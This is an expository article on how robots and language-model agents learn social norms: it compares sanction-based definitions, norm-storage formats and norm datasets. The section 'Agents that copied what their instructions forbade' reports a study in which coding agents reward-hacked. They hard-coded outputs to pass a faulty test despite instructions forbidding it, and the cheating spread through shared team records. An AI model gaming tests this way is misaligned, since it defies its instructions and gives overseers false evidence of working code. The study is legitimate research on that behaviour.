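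To use the clues about cost and benefit, a robot must also understand what people want and compare what they did with what they could have done. According to Malle and colleagues, no algorithm could do this in 2019. One popular technique, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers what people seem to value from their actions and the rewards and punishments they receive. Without additions, it couldn't distinguish actions that benefit the person from actions that benefit the community.

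### A definition based on sanctions

If disapproval is the most reliable clue, one could define norms by it, roughly as Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) do in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They first define a convention as a pattern of behavior that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. For example, English speakers answer the phone with "hello" because others do, and would switch to another word if everyone else did. Leibo and colleagues call behavior *normative* when a widespread and conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A sanction, in their definition, is any word or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, including gossip that the offender never hears.

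The two definitions have a mathematical form. Leibo and colleagues model a person as a system that predicts what to do next from its memories. Let *p*(*a* | *m*) be the probability that someone with memories *m* performs action *a* in some situation. To test whether she is sensitive to sanctions, the theorist adds to her memories that somebody disapproved of *a*, which gives an altered set *m*′. She is sensitive if

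*p*(*a* | *m*′) < *p*(*a* | *m*)

so that she is now less likely to do it. The test for sensitivity to convention changes a different part of her memories. It replaces occasions on which people did *a* with occasions on which they did something else, and she is sensitive to convention if she becomes less likely to do *a* and now prefers the alternative. The same two edits could be made to a robot's records. If changing how often people do something changes what the robot considers obligatory, while their reactions stay the same, the robot is reading frequency as obligation.

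This account handles the difficult cases well. Eating ice cream is common but not obligatory, because nobody sanctions people for not eating it. Cheating can be common and still violate a norm, because people condemn it. The norm of raising a hand before speaking applies only to pupils, because teachers scold pupils who call out but nobody scolds the teacher. Prohibitions also become easier to learn, because a newcomer can hear people complain about a violation she never saw.

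Malle and colleagues would object that a community might have a norm it has never needed to enforce. Leibo and colleagues can reply that they define sanctions broadly enough to include a mild reminder or a disapproving remark about someone absent. Even so, a rule that nobody has ever broken or mentioned would not count as a norm. This dispute is only about a definition, but a robot that relied on sanctions to identify norms would miss such a rule until somebody broke it.

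A more serious problem is that this definition also counts approval as a sanction. If people widely praise paying for a stranger's coffee, the act is normative under that definition, even though nobody demands it.

Sanctions can also be hard to recognize. Leibo and colleagues retell the story of the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada and misunderstood their repeated warnings against showing emotion in public. Her hosts had to use stronger and stronger sanctions before she understood. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will adopt a population's existing norms, but they assume that a newcomer can tell which actions are sanctions.

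### Newcomers that copied too much

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested newcomers of this kind in *Reading the Room*. In each community, two language-model agents debated difficult multiple-choice questions, exchanging answers and reasons over several rounds. A third agent, the newcomer, then joined. Each community enforced an arbitrary rule that nobody explained to the newcomer. If the newcomer's latest message followed the rule, the others shared their reasoning. If not, they replied "No response." The newcomer, a small model called Gemma 3 4B, answered more accurately when it could see the others' reasoning, which gave it an incentive to learn the rule. It only observed at first and took part more often as a series of 50 questions went on.

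The researchers wrote 48 such rules, which included adding a lightning-bolt emoji, opening with "Great question!" and replacing the word "and" with the invented word "drendal". They made the rules arbitrary so that a model could not have already learned them from its training data.

Remembering past debates was not enough. Newcomers with a record of their last ten debates largely failed to follow the rules, even when the model was Claude Sonnet, which is much more capable than Gemma 3 4B. The researchers therefore added a *normative module*, a separate step that rewrites the newcomer's message to fit the community's rule. They tried four designs:

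- *Direct Edit* rewrites the message to match transcripts of the other agents.
- *Infer + Edit* first describes the rule in words and then applies it.
- *Contrastive* compares messages that followed the rule with messages that met a refusal.
- *Theory of Mind* estimates what each of the other agents believes the rule to be and how strongly it enforces it.

The modules helped, but how much depended on the model and the type of rule. Newcomers followed the rules 69% of the time on average when Gemma 4 31B ran the module, and about 35% of the time with either of two other models. They did better at inserting a symbol or a fixed phrase (61%) than at using a word an exact number of times (17%).

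The next experiment concerns the confusion between behavior and obligation. The researchers gave individual members of the community quirks that nobody enforced. For instance, one agent might write only in lowercase, while the community's actual rule was to include a smiley face. A newcomer could ignore the quirks without losing access to the debate.

The newcomers copied the quirks anyway. The better a model followed the real rule, the more it copied the quirks too, and many models copied quirks more often than they followed the rule. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take refusals into account, reduced the copying but did not stop it. In one community whose only rule was to include a lightning bolt, one module's description of the rule also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", and gave each a purpose. This goes further than the inference at the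 start of this section, because it derives an obligation from one agent's habit rather than from what *most* people do.

Two features of the experiment make the copying look somewhat worse than it was. First, Wynn and colleagues counted a message as copying if it contained at least one of the quirks. If a newcomer copied each of three quirks 40% of the time, independently, 78% of its messages would count as copying, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the rate for a single rule. Second, the Direct Edit module's prompt told it to make messages consistent with the "communication patterns" in the transcripts, which is practically a request to copy everything. That doesn't explain the copying by the Contrastive module, which was told to find the minimal rule that explained the refusals.

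Wynn and colleagues then limited the newcomer to 200 words, told it and its module about the limit, and gave the other agents long-winded quirks, such as opening each answer with a Shakespearean sonnet, so that copying a quirk left fewer words for the rest of the answer. Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply with nearly every module and model, and by more than 50% for Gemma 4 31B, which had done best. A newcomer that understood which behavior mattered would have dropped the sonnet and kept the rule. Preschool children do better in this respect, according to Keupp and colleagues (2016), whom Wynn and colleagues cite for the finding that children copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a drawback.

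These results come from small communities and mostly from modest models, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. Still, they show that a system can follow a community's rule most of the time without identifying it. Someone who tested the newcomer only in a community without quirks would have overestimated what it had learned.

### Agents that copied what their instructions forbade

In the debates, nobody told the newcomer the rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that did have explicit instructions. The agents wrote code that had to pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty and failed every correct program. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The instructions forbade this and told agents to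 stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Of the agents who saw a cheat labeled "accepted," 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Such a record shows both what a teammate did and whether the system approved. To separate the two, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When the cheat was labeled as accepted, 96% copied it, but only 68% did so when the label had an added note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Most agents also copied a cheat that the automatic check had rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. Approval clearly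 increased cheating, but seeing the behavior had a considerable effect even when the record showed disapproval.

Vaid's main explanation is that agents treated acceptance as permission, and some of them wrote this in their reasoning. If so, they made the same mistake as someone who takes common behavior to be permitted, though one teammate's success doesn't make a behavior common. But agents also learned from the record how to pass a test that honest code could not pass. Among agents working alone, seeing an anonymous snippet of cheating code raised the number who cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60, and attributing the snippet to an accepted teammate made no further difference. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. They had no cheat to imitate, so part of the effect probably comes from learning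 that honest attempts fail.

One experiment tried to block the step from behavior to permission with a heading, which said that the record described what teammates did and was for information only. With OpenAI's gpt-4.1, this reduced cheating only from 86% to 80%. A note admitting that the test was faulty reduced it to 44%. Labeling information as merely descriptive therefore may not stop a language model from acting on it. (Robots that store frequency and obligation in separate fields avoid relying on such a label.)

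Warnings from honest teammates worked better when the cheat was not labeled as accepted in the record. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when it was labeled as accepted. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

Cheating could spread without any labels. Vaid connected agents in networks of 256, let each see the code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater. On one programming problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. No agent cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

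### When a machine changes the norm it is learning

A robot that misreads a habit as a rule can make the habit more common. Suppose that 60% of customers take milk when they pour their own coffee. If a robot pours half the cups in the shop and adds milk to every one, a second robot that counts cups will find milk in 80% of them, and so have stronger evidence for the nonexistent rule than the first robot had.

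People can also change their behavior when they learn what is common. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, left messages on the doors of 290 households in San Marcos, California, telling each how much electricity it and the average neighbor had used. Households that had used more than average cut their daily use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours in the short term. Those that had used less increased theirs by 0.89, and their use was still higher three weeks after the second message.

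The researchers added a hand-drawn face for half of the households, which smiled if the household used less electricity than average and frowned if it used more. Low users who received a smile increased their use by only 0.24 kilowatt-hours, which was not statistically significant, while high users who received a frown cut theirs by 1.72. The sign of approval seems to have kept the low users from increasing their use toward the average.

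There was no group without a message, so some of the change may be chance. Households with an unusually high or low week tend to be closer to average the next. But this should have affected low users with and without a smile equally, so it cannot easily explain why only those without one rose significantly. The comparison would be more convincing if the researchers had tested the difference between the two groups directly instead of mainly comparing each with its own baseline. A home robot that reports what the neighbors do perhaps should still mention what they approve of.

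A robot can also influence norms through the way it asks questions. Jackson and Williams (2018) argue that the usual design of robot dialogue systems can mislead people about what a robot is willing to do and weaken people's own application of moral norms in that context. Suppose a customer tells a robot to throw away somebody else's bag, and there are two bags. If the robot asks "Which one?" before it has considered whether to obey, it implies that throwing away either would be fine, even though it may refuse once it knows which bag the customer means.

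Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, think robots have more influence of this kind than other technologies because people naturally perceive them as moral agents. They conclude that a robot must follow human moral norms and also make clear in conversation that it intends to. If their concern is justified, customers who had grown used to a robot's casual "Which one?" might object less to the request itself, and a survey of those customers could then teach the weaker norm to the next robot.

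## Storing frequency and obligation separately in a robot

Suppose a robot's memory contains the entry "be quiet in the library: 0.9". The number could mean that 90% of visitors are quiet, that 90% of survey respondents said visitors must be quiet, or that the robot assigns the rule 90% confidence. A robot that stores only the number cannot later determine which meaning is correct. Roboticists have proposed several formats for such entries, only some of which store what people do separately from what they demand.

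### One interval for each norm

In the format that Sarathy and colleagues proposed in 2017, each entry has a setting, an action, a label ("obligatory", "forbidden" or "permissible"), and a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. Their invented examples for a library include [0.9, 1] for the obligation to be quiet, [0.8, 0.95] for the permission to read, and [0.3, 0.6] for a prohibition on talking.

The pairs come from *Dempster-Shafer theory*, a mathematical method for combining uncertain evidence. In ordinary probability, someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that talking is forbidden must think there is a 70% chance that it is not. Dempster-Shafer theory lets her leave part of the 100% uncommitted to either side. The lower number, *belief*, is the weight of the evidence that supports the claim. The upper number, *plausibility*, is the weight of the evidence that does not contradict it. With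 [0.3, 0.6], 30% of the weight supports a prohibition on talking, 40% counts against it, and 30% counts neither way. A robot with no evidence about an action starts at [0, 1], which is different from assigning even chances.

The algorithm learns from one respondent at a time. For a plain Yes (1) or No (0), its formulas reduce to

new belief = *p*₁ × old belief + *p*₂ × answer

new plausibility = *p*₁ × old plausibility + *p*₂ × answer

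where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the weights of the old evidence and the new answer, and add up to 1. Suppose *p*₂ is 0.1. A Yes from the first respondent changes the interval from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1], and a No from the second changes it to [0.09, 0.9]. Every answer shrinks the interval by a tenth, whichever answer it is, so after 30 answers the interval is only about 0.04 wide. Its width therefore depends on how many people have answered. Its position depends on how many of them said Yes, with later answers counting for more than earlier ones.

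Sarathy and colleagues ran the algorithm on answers from their survey about what is allowed in a library and on a jogging path. They used 30 respondents and six actions for each place, and four of the actions were the same in both. The intervals narrowed toward the share of respondents who had said Yes, so the algorithm learned that running is fine on a jogging path but not in a library. This shows that the algorithm can learn different norms for different settings, but not that the community has these norms, because the algorithm only recovered the average of the answers the researchers gave it.

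The format also accepts evidence from signs and from behavior, and this is where descriptive and injunctive norms get mixed up. A student who is reading counts as endorsing the permission to read. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle suggest in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* that a person who is quiet in a library can even count as endorsing the *obligation* to be quiet, but that person may just have nobody to talk to. A robot could code coffee drinkers the same way, with a 1 for each customer who takes milk and a 0 for each who doesn't. If 60% took milk, its belief that milk is obligatory would settle at around 0.6, the same value it would reach if 60% of customers had told it that milk was obligatory.

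It is also unclear how to code people who are doing something else. At any moment, most library visitors are not using a computer. If each of them counted as a 0, the robot's confidence that visitors are allowed to use the computers would fall. The format also allows the value "unknown", but if the robot coded all such people that way, its observations could only add 1s. The few people who eat in the library would then gradually raise its confidence that eating is allowed toward certainty.

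The data record the source and reliability weight of each piece of evidence. A designer could therefore separate observations from statements before running the algorithm, or give observations less weight. Giving them less weight would only slow the confusion, though, and nobody can separate the two kinds of evidence once they have gone into the same interval.

### Force and prevalence as two numbers

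The format in the 2020 proposal by Malle and colleagues has separate numbers for demand and behavior. They write a norm as

*N* = ⟨*S*, *C*, *A*, *D*, *P*⟩

where *S* is the community, *C* the context and *A* the action. *D* is the *deontic force*, or how strongly the community demands or forbids the action. It runs from −1 for the strongest prohibitions, through 0 for permissions, to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. *P* is prevalence. The robot could also store an interval for each of these two numbers to show how uncertain it is.

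The robot uses each norm's force when it plans. In the usual approach to planning, the designer assigns a reward to each outcome, and the software looks for the actions that earn the most. Malle and colleagues object that for such a robot the end entirely justifies the means. In their sketch, the robot instead receives a penalty for each norm it violates, one that takes the norm's force into account, and tries to keep the total penalty low. It gets no reward for complying, because otherwise it could collect endless rewards for things it was not doing, such as crashing into furniture. Ordinary goals go on the same scale. "Be efficient", for example, might be a mild prescription with a force of 0.3.

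A robot could give each violation a penalty equal to the norm's force. If "wait in line" has a force of 0.7 and the time lost by waiting has a penalty of 0.3, a robot fetching coffee waits. If the robot is instead fetching water for a customer who has fainted, and "help in an emergency" has a force of 0.9, the penalty for waiting rises to 1.2 (0.3 for the lost time plus 0.9 for failing to help), so the robot pushes in. Malle and colleagues want robots to make trade-offs of this kind, and give the example of lying to save someone's life.

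Prevalence is not part of this calculation or of the robot's stored list of norms, which the researchers picture as a cube of contexts, actions and degrees of force. They write that norms favor actions that other community members have performed. But the plan has no term for past behavior, so past behavior could matter only if it had already affected the force.

A robot that plans only by how strongly each norm obliges, ignoring how common the behavior is, will not pour milk into every cup just because most customers take it. This assumes that nobody mistook the habit for an obligation when compiling the list of norms. But the robot still needs to know what people usually do. To get through a crowded hospital corridor, for instance, it has to predict where people will walk, and their opinions about where one ought to walk are only a rough guide.

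Prevalence does affect what goes on the list, because Malle and colleagues require compliance as well as demand. In a café where everybody wants customers to clear their tables but most forget, clearing one's table would not be a norm under their definition, even though the tuple could represent it with a high force and a low prevalence.

### Separate slots for behavior and evaluation

In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2022) reject the requirement that a norm meet both conditions. They call it an "optimal world assumption" because it presupposes that people do what they demand of one another, and they give cheating as a counterexample.

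They store each norm in a *norm frame*, a record with four slots:

- *Behavior*, such as eating.
- *Context*, such as on a bus. This slot can stay empty.
- *Evaluation*, which is "obligatory", "optional" or "impermissible". If the robot cannot narrow it down to one of these, it can use "permissible", which means obligatory or optional, or "omissible", which means optional or impermissible.
- *Prevalence*, which is "continuously", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never".

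A frame must have a behavior and an evaluation, a prevalence, or both. Olson and Forbus call it an injunctive norm if the evaluation is "obligatory" or "impermissible", and a descriptive norm if the prevalence is "often" or "continuously". A frame can be both or neither. From the sentences "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal", their system learned that stealing is impermissible and that it happens sometimes, so the frame is an injunctive norm but not a descriptive one. The definition of a descriptive norm leaves out things that people never do. If nobody shouts in a library, that would count only if someone entered it under a different behavior, such as being quiet.

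The wording of a sentence determines which slot it fills. The system takes "should", "must" and plain commands such as "Walk in the hallway" to mean that an action is obligatory, and "should not" or "do not" to mean that it is impermissible. It takes "can" and "may" to mean that the action is optional, on the grounds that a speaker who thought it obligatory would have said so. Sentences such as "People often cry at funerals" go into the prevalence slot. The system keeps separate evidence for each slot, so a hundred reports that library visitors are quiet would not count as evidence about whether they have to be.

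The table shows how each format would store some of the cases from the coffee shop.

| Case | Sarathy and colleagues | Malle and colleagues | Olson and Forbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting in line, which is common and demanded | Obligatory | High force, high prevalence | Obligatory, often |
| Taking milk, which is common but not demanded | Permissible | Not a norm | Optional, often |
| Clearing one's table, where customers expect it but often forget | Obligatory | Not a norm if too few people do it | Obligatory, sometimes |
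| An action that people merely suggest, compared with one they require | No difference in the label | Different force | No difference in the label |

The norm frame handles the conflict between practice and approval best, but it cannot record how strong a demand is. A designer could fix this by replacing the labels in the evaluation slot with Malle and colleagues' scale of force.

### What the tests of the norm frame left out

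Olson and Forbus tested their system on 100 sentences that express norms, half of each kind, and 135 that do not. They wrote some of the norms themselves and simplified others from etiquette books and websites. Some of the 135 came from simplified Wikipedia articles on subjects such as mathematics and Immanuel Kant. They wrote the rest to resemble the norms, for example "Karli yelled in the library" to match "You should not yell in the library".

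The system recognized all 100 norms and misclassified four of the other sentences as norms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of norms found with the share of finds that are correct, was 0.98 out of 1. The researchers then asked it questions such as "How often is someone stealing?", and it answered all 47 correctly for each kind of norm.

These results show that the system can store the two kinds of norm separately when the sentences clearly distinguish them. The researchers chose sentences to cover the patterns that their rules detect, and they tested the system only on what it had just learned. Real speakers don't always make the distinction so clearly. A librarian who tells a child "We don't run in here" is forbidding it, but the sentence is worded as a description of what people do. Someone who says "You should try the soup" is not imposing a duty, although the system takes "should"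 to mean "obligatory". A fairer test would use sentences from people who had never seen the rules.

The prevalence slot also stores what people say about how common a behavior is, which is closer to an empirical expectation than to actual prevalence. If customers wrongly tell the robot that hardly anyone clears the table, it will store their mistake. The experiments also did not test whether a robot with two slots behaves better than a robot with one.

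### Combining statements that conflict

A robot that learns from what people tell it also needs a way to handle disagreement. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) gives the example of a visitor to an imaginary island who wants to know what its people, the Flarps, think about wearing shoes in public. Her friend Karli, who lives on the island, whispers to her in the library that "you don't have to wear shoes in public". Later, in a coffee shop, the visitor sees a boss scold the barista, Demarcus, who then yells at a customer to put on his shoes.

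Karli's remark means that shoes are not obligatory, but it leaves open whether they are optional or forbidden. Dempster-Shafer theory can represent this by giving weight to "omissible", which covers both possibilities, without dividing the weight between them. The visitor gives Karli's statement a reliability of 0.9 and Demarcus's 0.3. The remaining weight, 0.1 for Karli and 0.7 for Demarcus, goes to "don't know".

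*Dempster's rule* combines the two statements by multiplying each part of one with each part of the other.

| | Karli: omissible (0.9) | Karli: don't know (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Demarcus: obligatory (0.3) | Contradiction: 0.27 | Obligatory: 0.03 |
| Demarcus: don't know (0.7) | Omissible: 0.63 | Don't know: 0.07 |

Shoes cannot be both obligatory and omissible, so the rule discards the 0.27 and divides the other values by 0.73, their total. "Omissible" gets 0.63 / 0.73, or about 0.86, "obligatory" gets about 0.04, and about 0.10 stays undecided. The visitor's belief that the Flarps let people leave their shoes off is 0.86, and its plausibility is 0.96.

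Olson accepts a claim as true if the midpoint of belief and plausibility is at least 0.9, a threshold the thesis describes as arbitrary. Here the midpoint is 0.91, so the visitor concludes that the Flarps do not require shoes. If she had given Demarcus a reliability of 0.4, the midpoint would have been 0.89 and she would not have accepted the claim.

Demarcus's statement gets less weight because he was under pressure from his boss and might have yelled the same thing whatever he believed. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might likewise condemn it at a table full of vegans. Olson suggests that a listener can estimate reliability by asking how often she would give her true opinion in the speaker's position. A robot has never been in that position, and the thesis describes this as an unsolved problem. In the thesis's experiment on learning a population's norms, every statement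 had a reliability of 0.9, so it did not test the unequal weights that the shoe example depends on.

Giving Demarcus less weight makes sense for finding out what he thinks, but less so for finding out what people demand. If the boss was angry about barefoot customers, somebody in that shop enforces a rule about shoes, and a barefoot visitor should expect trouble whatever Demarcus believes. Karli and Demarcus may not disagree, because she was talking about public places in general and he was talking to a customer in a shop, which may have its own rule. The calculation treats both as statements about wearing shoes in public.

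Dempster's rule can also hide disagreement. In an example from Olson and Forbus, a robot receives five statements about eating on the bus, each with a reliability of 0.9. A bus driver and a sign indicate that it is optional, two friends say not to do it, and a stranger says one should. The rule gives both "optional" and "impermissible" an interval of [0.47, 0.48]. These intervals are very narrow, although the rule discarded about 99.8% of the combined weight as contradictory.

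The effect is greater when one side has a small majority. Suppose that ten people, each with a reliability of 0.9, tell a robot whether it may vacuum during a party. Six say it is optional and four say it is forbidden. If answers kept arriving in these proportions, the algorithm from Sarathy and colleagues would settle at around 0.6. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.99 that vacuuming is optional after only ten statements, because the four objections cancel four approvals and leave two. That is reasonable if the ten people are witnesses to a single fact. But if the community is divided six to four, a robot with a belief of 0.99 would vacuum without accounting for the people who object.

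Olson does fix two other weaknesses of the rule. A speaker with a reliability of 1 would cancel out everyone who disagreed, so the revised rule always leaves some doubt about each statement. The revised rule also counts each piece of evidence only once, so remembering Karli's remark again doesn't make it more convincing. One person could still distort the result by making many new statements, so Olson suggests counting only each speaker's most recent statement.

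### Recording whose norm it is

Later versions of this work no longer have a slot for prevalence. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) define a norm by an agent, a behavior, a context and a deontic status, as in "Leo believes cooking in the morning is impermissible." The norm frame in Olson's thesis has slots for context, behavior and evaluation, and a footnote mentions prevalence only as a slot that one could add.

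These versions add a record of whose opinion each norm is. The system keeps each person's opinions in a separate compartment of its memory and can pool the compartments of a group. Storing survey answers this way would keep a respondent's own view separate from the community's, provided the question made clear which one the respondent should give.

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) also distinguishes what people say from what they believe. If Karli says "do not share my medical records", a system can infer that she would object if it told her mother about her prescriptions. But this is only an estimate, because she may be happy for her mother to know and not have thought to say so.

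The thesis applies these ideas to SocialBot, a software assistant that tells people about one another's likes and dislikes. SocialBot treats sharing this information as forbidden unless the person it concerns has permitted it. It responded correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues, which Olson and Salas-Damian wrote to cover the different ways a user's instructions can conflict. SocialBot does not need data on how often people share such information, because the person concerned decides whether it may be shared.

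Prevalence matters again when a robot learns by watching people, which Olson leaves to future work. Wynn and colleagues staged debates in which newcomers learned partly by watching. Their Theory of Mind module recorded each agent's apparent belief about the norm, and separately rated how actively the agent was teaching the norm and how strongly it was enforcing it, each as "none", "weak" or "strong".

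The enforcement rating did not stop newcomers from copying quirks, perhaps partly because the record has one enforcement value per agent rather than one per behavior. Suppose an agent always writes in lowercase and refuses to answer messages without a smiley face. The module could record the agent's norm as "write in lowercase and include a smiley face" and mark all of it as strongly enforced. To avoid this, it would need separate entries for the two behaviors, with enforcement "none" for the lowercase letters.

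## Language models as a source of norms for robots

Surveys are a slow way to supply a robot's norms, whatever format it uses for them. Malle and colleagues covered eight scenes, while a household robot will meet thousands of combinations of place, person and action. A large language model can produce an answer for any of them within seconds. It has learned from enormous amounts of text in which people complain about queue-jumpers, give advice on etiquette and describe ordinary days. That text contains evidence of both what people do and what they demand, so it isn't obvious which a model's answer reflects.

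### Robots that get their norms from a model

*NormAct* (2026) tests whether the software that plans a robot's actions will follow a norm that nobody has mentioned, for instance by waiting, asking permission or using a crosswalk. In one comparison, the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro as the planner throughout and varied the information it received. General norms retrieved for the task improved its behavior less than either a description of the relevant parts of the scene or a cue that a second model, NormPredictor, wrote for the situation.

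In other systems, the norms come from the planning model itself. In *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* (2026), the basic prompt tells the model to "understand human behaviors, infer intentions, and plan safe, smooth, and socially appropriate paths", but doesn't name any norms. The model has to use its own information about how people move to predict what they will do, and about what they approve of to choose an appropriate path.

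A model trained on people's judgments can still do better than a general one. In *E-SocialNav*, Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a fairly small set of human annotations, and it produced socially compliant behavior more consistently than general models without that training.

### What the labels in norm datasets mean

Researchers have also built large datasets of norms for training and testing models. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) collected 155,000 norms in *NormBank* for use in AI systems, including social robots. They gave American workers on Mechanical Turk a behavior and a setting, and asked when the behavior would be "expected", "okay" or "unexpected". For example, drinking coffee in a café is fine for a customer but not for a barista who is working. Recording roles avoids the mistake of applying a rule for pupils to their teacher.

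The three labels are defined less carefully. A behavior is "expected" if it is a duty *or* very probable, "okay" if it is permitted *or* moderately probable, and "unexpected" if it is forbidden, taboo *or* very improbable. The table shows how each half of these definitions applies to the coffee shop.

| Behavior | Label if the annotator thinks of duty | Label if the annotator thinks of probability |
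|---|---|---|
| Standing in line | Expected | Expected |
| Taking milk | Okay | Expected |
| Clearing one's table, where customers should but often forget | Expected | Okay |
| Bringing a guide dog | Okay | Unexpected |
| Reaching over the counter | Unexpected | Unexpected |

If an annotator labels guide dogs in a shop "unexpected", a robot that uses the label cannot tell whether the annotator meant that they are rare there or that the shop bans them. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) envisions robots that identify and punish norm violations, which would make this confusion more harmful.

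Ziems and colleagues deliberately used the language of expectation because they wanted regularities in behavior rather than moral judgments. Citing Cialdini, they encouraged annotators to find norms that "merely describe observable social life". But their definitions also included duty and taboo. Even an annotator who thought only of probability was reporting an empirical expectation, a belief about what people do, since nobody measured the behavior itself. When other people checked the annotations, a majority considered only about half of them fully correct. The researchers attribute such disagreements to differences in background, but ambiguous labels may also have contributed.

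For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) had workers write 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", in response to situations from Reddit, an advice column and short stories. Workers then made several separate judgments about each rule.

| Judgment | Question, in short | Range of answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social judgment | What does the rule imply about the action? | "Very bad" to "very good", with "expected / OK" in the middle | The approval expressed in the rule |
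| Anticipated agreement | What portion of people probably agree? | Almost no one to nearly everyone | Normative expectation |
| Legality | How legal is the action where you live? | Illegal, tolerated or legal | Law, as the worker understands it |
| Cultural pressure | How much pressure do you, or those you know, feel about it? | Strong pressure against to strong pressure for | Perceived demand |

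The middle answer to the first question, "expected / OK", is as ambiguous as NormBank's labels. The instructions define it as "Normal; generally expected by society" and give the examples of wearing clothes and arriving at work on time. Those examples are closer to duties, but "OK" would also cover taking milk. The question about cultural pressure can separate the two cases, because workers can mark taking milk as "discretionary". It can also separate duty from generosity, since paying for a stranger's coffee might be "very good" but few people feel pressure to do it.

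A roboticist could still misread the dataset, because Forbes and colleagues write that cultural pressure corresponds to descriptive norms and legality to prescriptive ones. In Cialdini's terms, cultural pressure is injunctive, since the label for strong pressure against an action reads "Culture frowns upon this action". They also call the rules themselves descriptive, meaning that the rules record people's moral judgments rather than prescribe what is right. None of the four questions is about how many people perform the action.

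"Expected", "unexpected", "normal" and "OK" are as risky in a question to a language model as in a survey of people, because they can refer to either behavior or approval. "Acceptable" and "frowned upon" refer more clearly to approval, and "How many customers out of ten do this?" refers to behavior.

### Predicting what people approve of

Language models are very good at predicting approval. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covers 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview, made by combining 37 behaviors with 15 situations. The study also had 555 American participants, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 ("extremely inappropriate") to 9 ("extremely appropriate"). Each model estimated the average American rating five times per scenario, and the researchers averaged the five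 estimates.

| Model | Average error, in points | Share of participants with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The models could answer in decimals while participants gave whole numbers, but this explains little of the models' advantage. When their answers were rounded to whole numbers, the models still did better than 96.0% to 99.6% of participants. GPT-5's estimates accounted for 91% of the variation in average ratings between scenarios, the most of any model, although GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the actual scores.

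The comparison does favor the models in another way, because they tried to predict the average rating while participants gave their own. A participant who enjoys singing on buses and rates it as appropriate would count as inaccurate, even if they know that others hate it. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is more an estimate of a shared standard than a personal preference. That is partly true, but they acknowledge that the comparison would be fairer if people were also asked to predict the average.

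Some individual errors were large. People rated reading in class 7.89 on average, but Claude Sonnet 4's estimate was 5.74 points too low and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 4.86 too low. A classroom robot using either estimate might discourage pupils from reading. Three of the four models also underrated reading in church, perhaps because their estimates reflected reading a novel rather than a hymn book. All four overrated kissing at the movies, possibly because films and novels make it seem more welcome than it is to other moviegoers.

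The models tended to err in the same direction, and the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60. Asking a second model is therefore a weaker check than it seems. Newer models may have corrected some of these mistakes, but agreement between them would not prove that they had.

The models predicted an injunctive norm. Nobody measured how many people read in church or kiss at the movies, so the scores don't measure how well the models would predict behavior. Pupils, for example, might rate using a phone in class as inappropriate and still do it every day.

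### Answers that lean toward an ideal

Language models can mix what is common with what is ideal, much as people did in Bear and Knobe's study when they judged what was normal. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues demonstrated this with an invented hobby, "glubbing", in *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2024), published in 2025 as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*. They gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's "glubbing hours", which averaged about 45, with a grade beside each number. They asked it to pick a sample number of hours, and repeated this 100 times for each way of grading.

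When longer hours earned better grades, the numbers GPT-4 picked averaged 46.7. When shorter hours earned better grades, they averaged 36.5. If the grades favored the middle, or if there were no grades, its picks did not differ significantly from the original list. The researchers measure the shift as

*α* = (*A* − *S*) × sign(*A* − *I*)

where *A* is the average the model reports, *S* is the number it picks and *I* is the ideal. The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so *α* is positive whenever the pick lies on the ideal's side of the average. With an average of 45, the shift was about 8.5 hours when less was better and 1.7 when more was better.

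GPT-4 gave roughly the right average when asked, whichever way the grades ran, so it had not misread the list. Only its picks changed with the direction of the grades, and an explicit instruction against this bias did not remove it.

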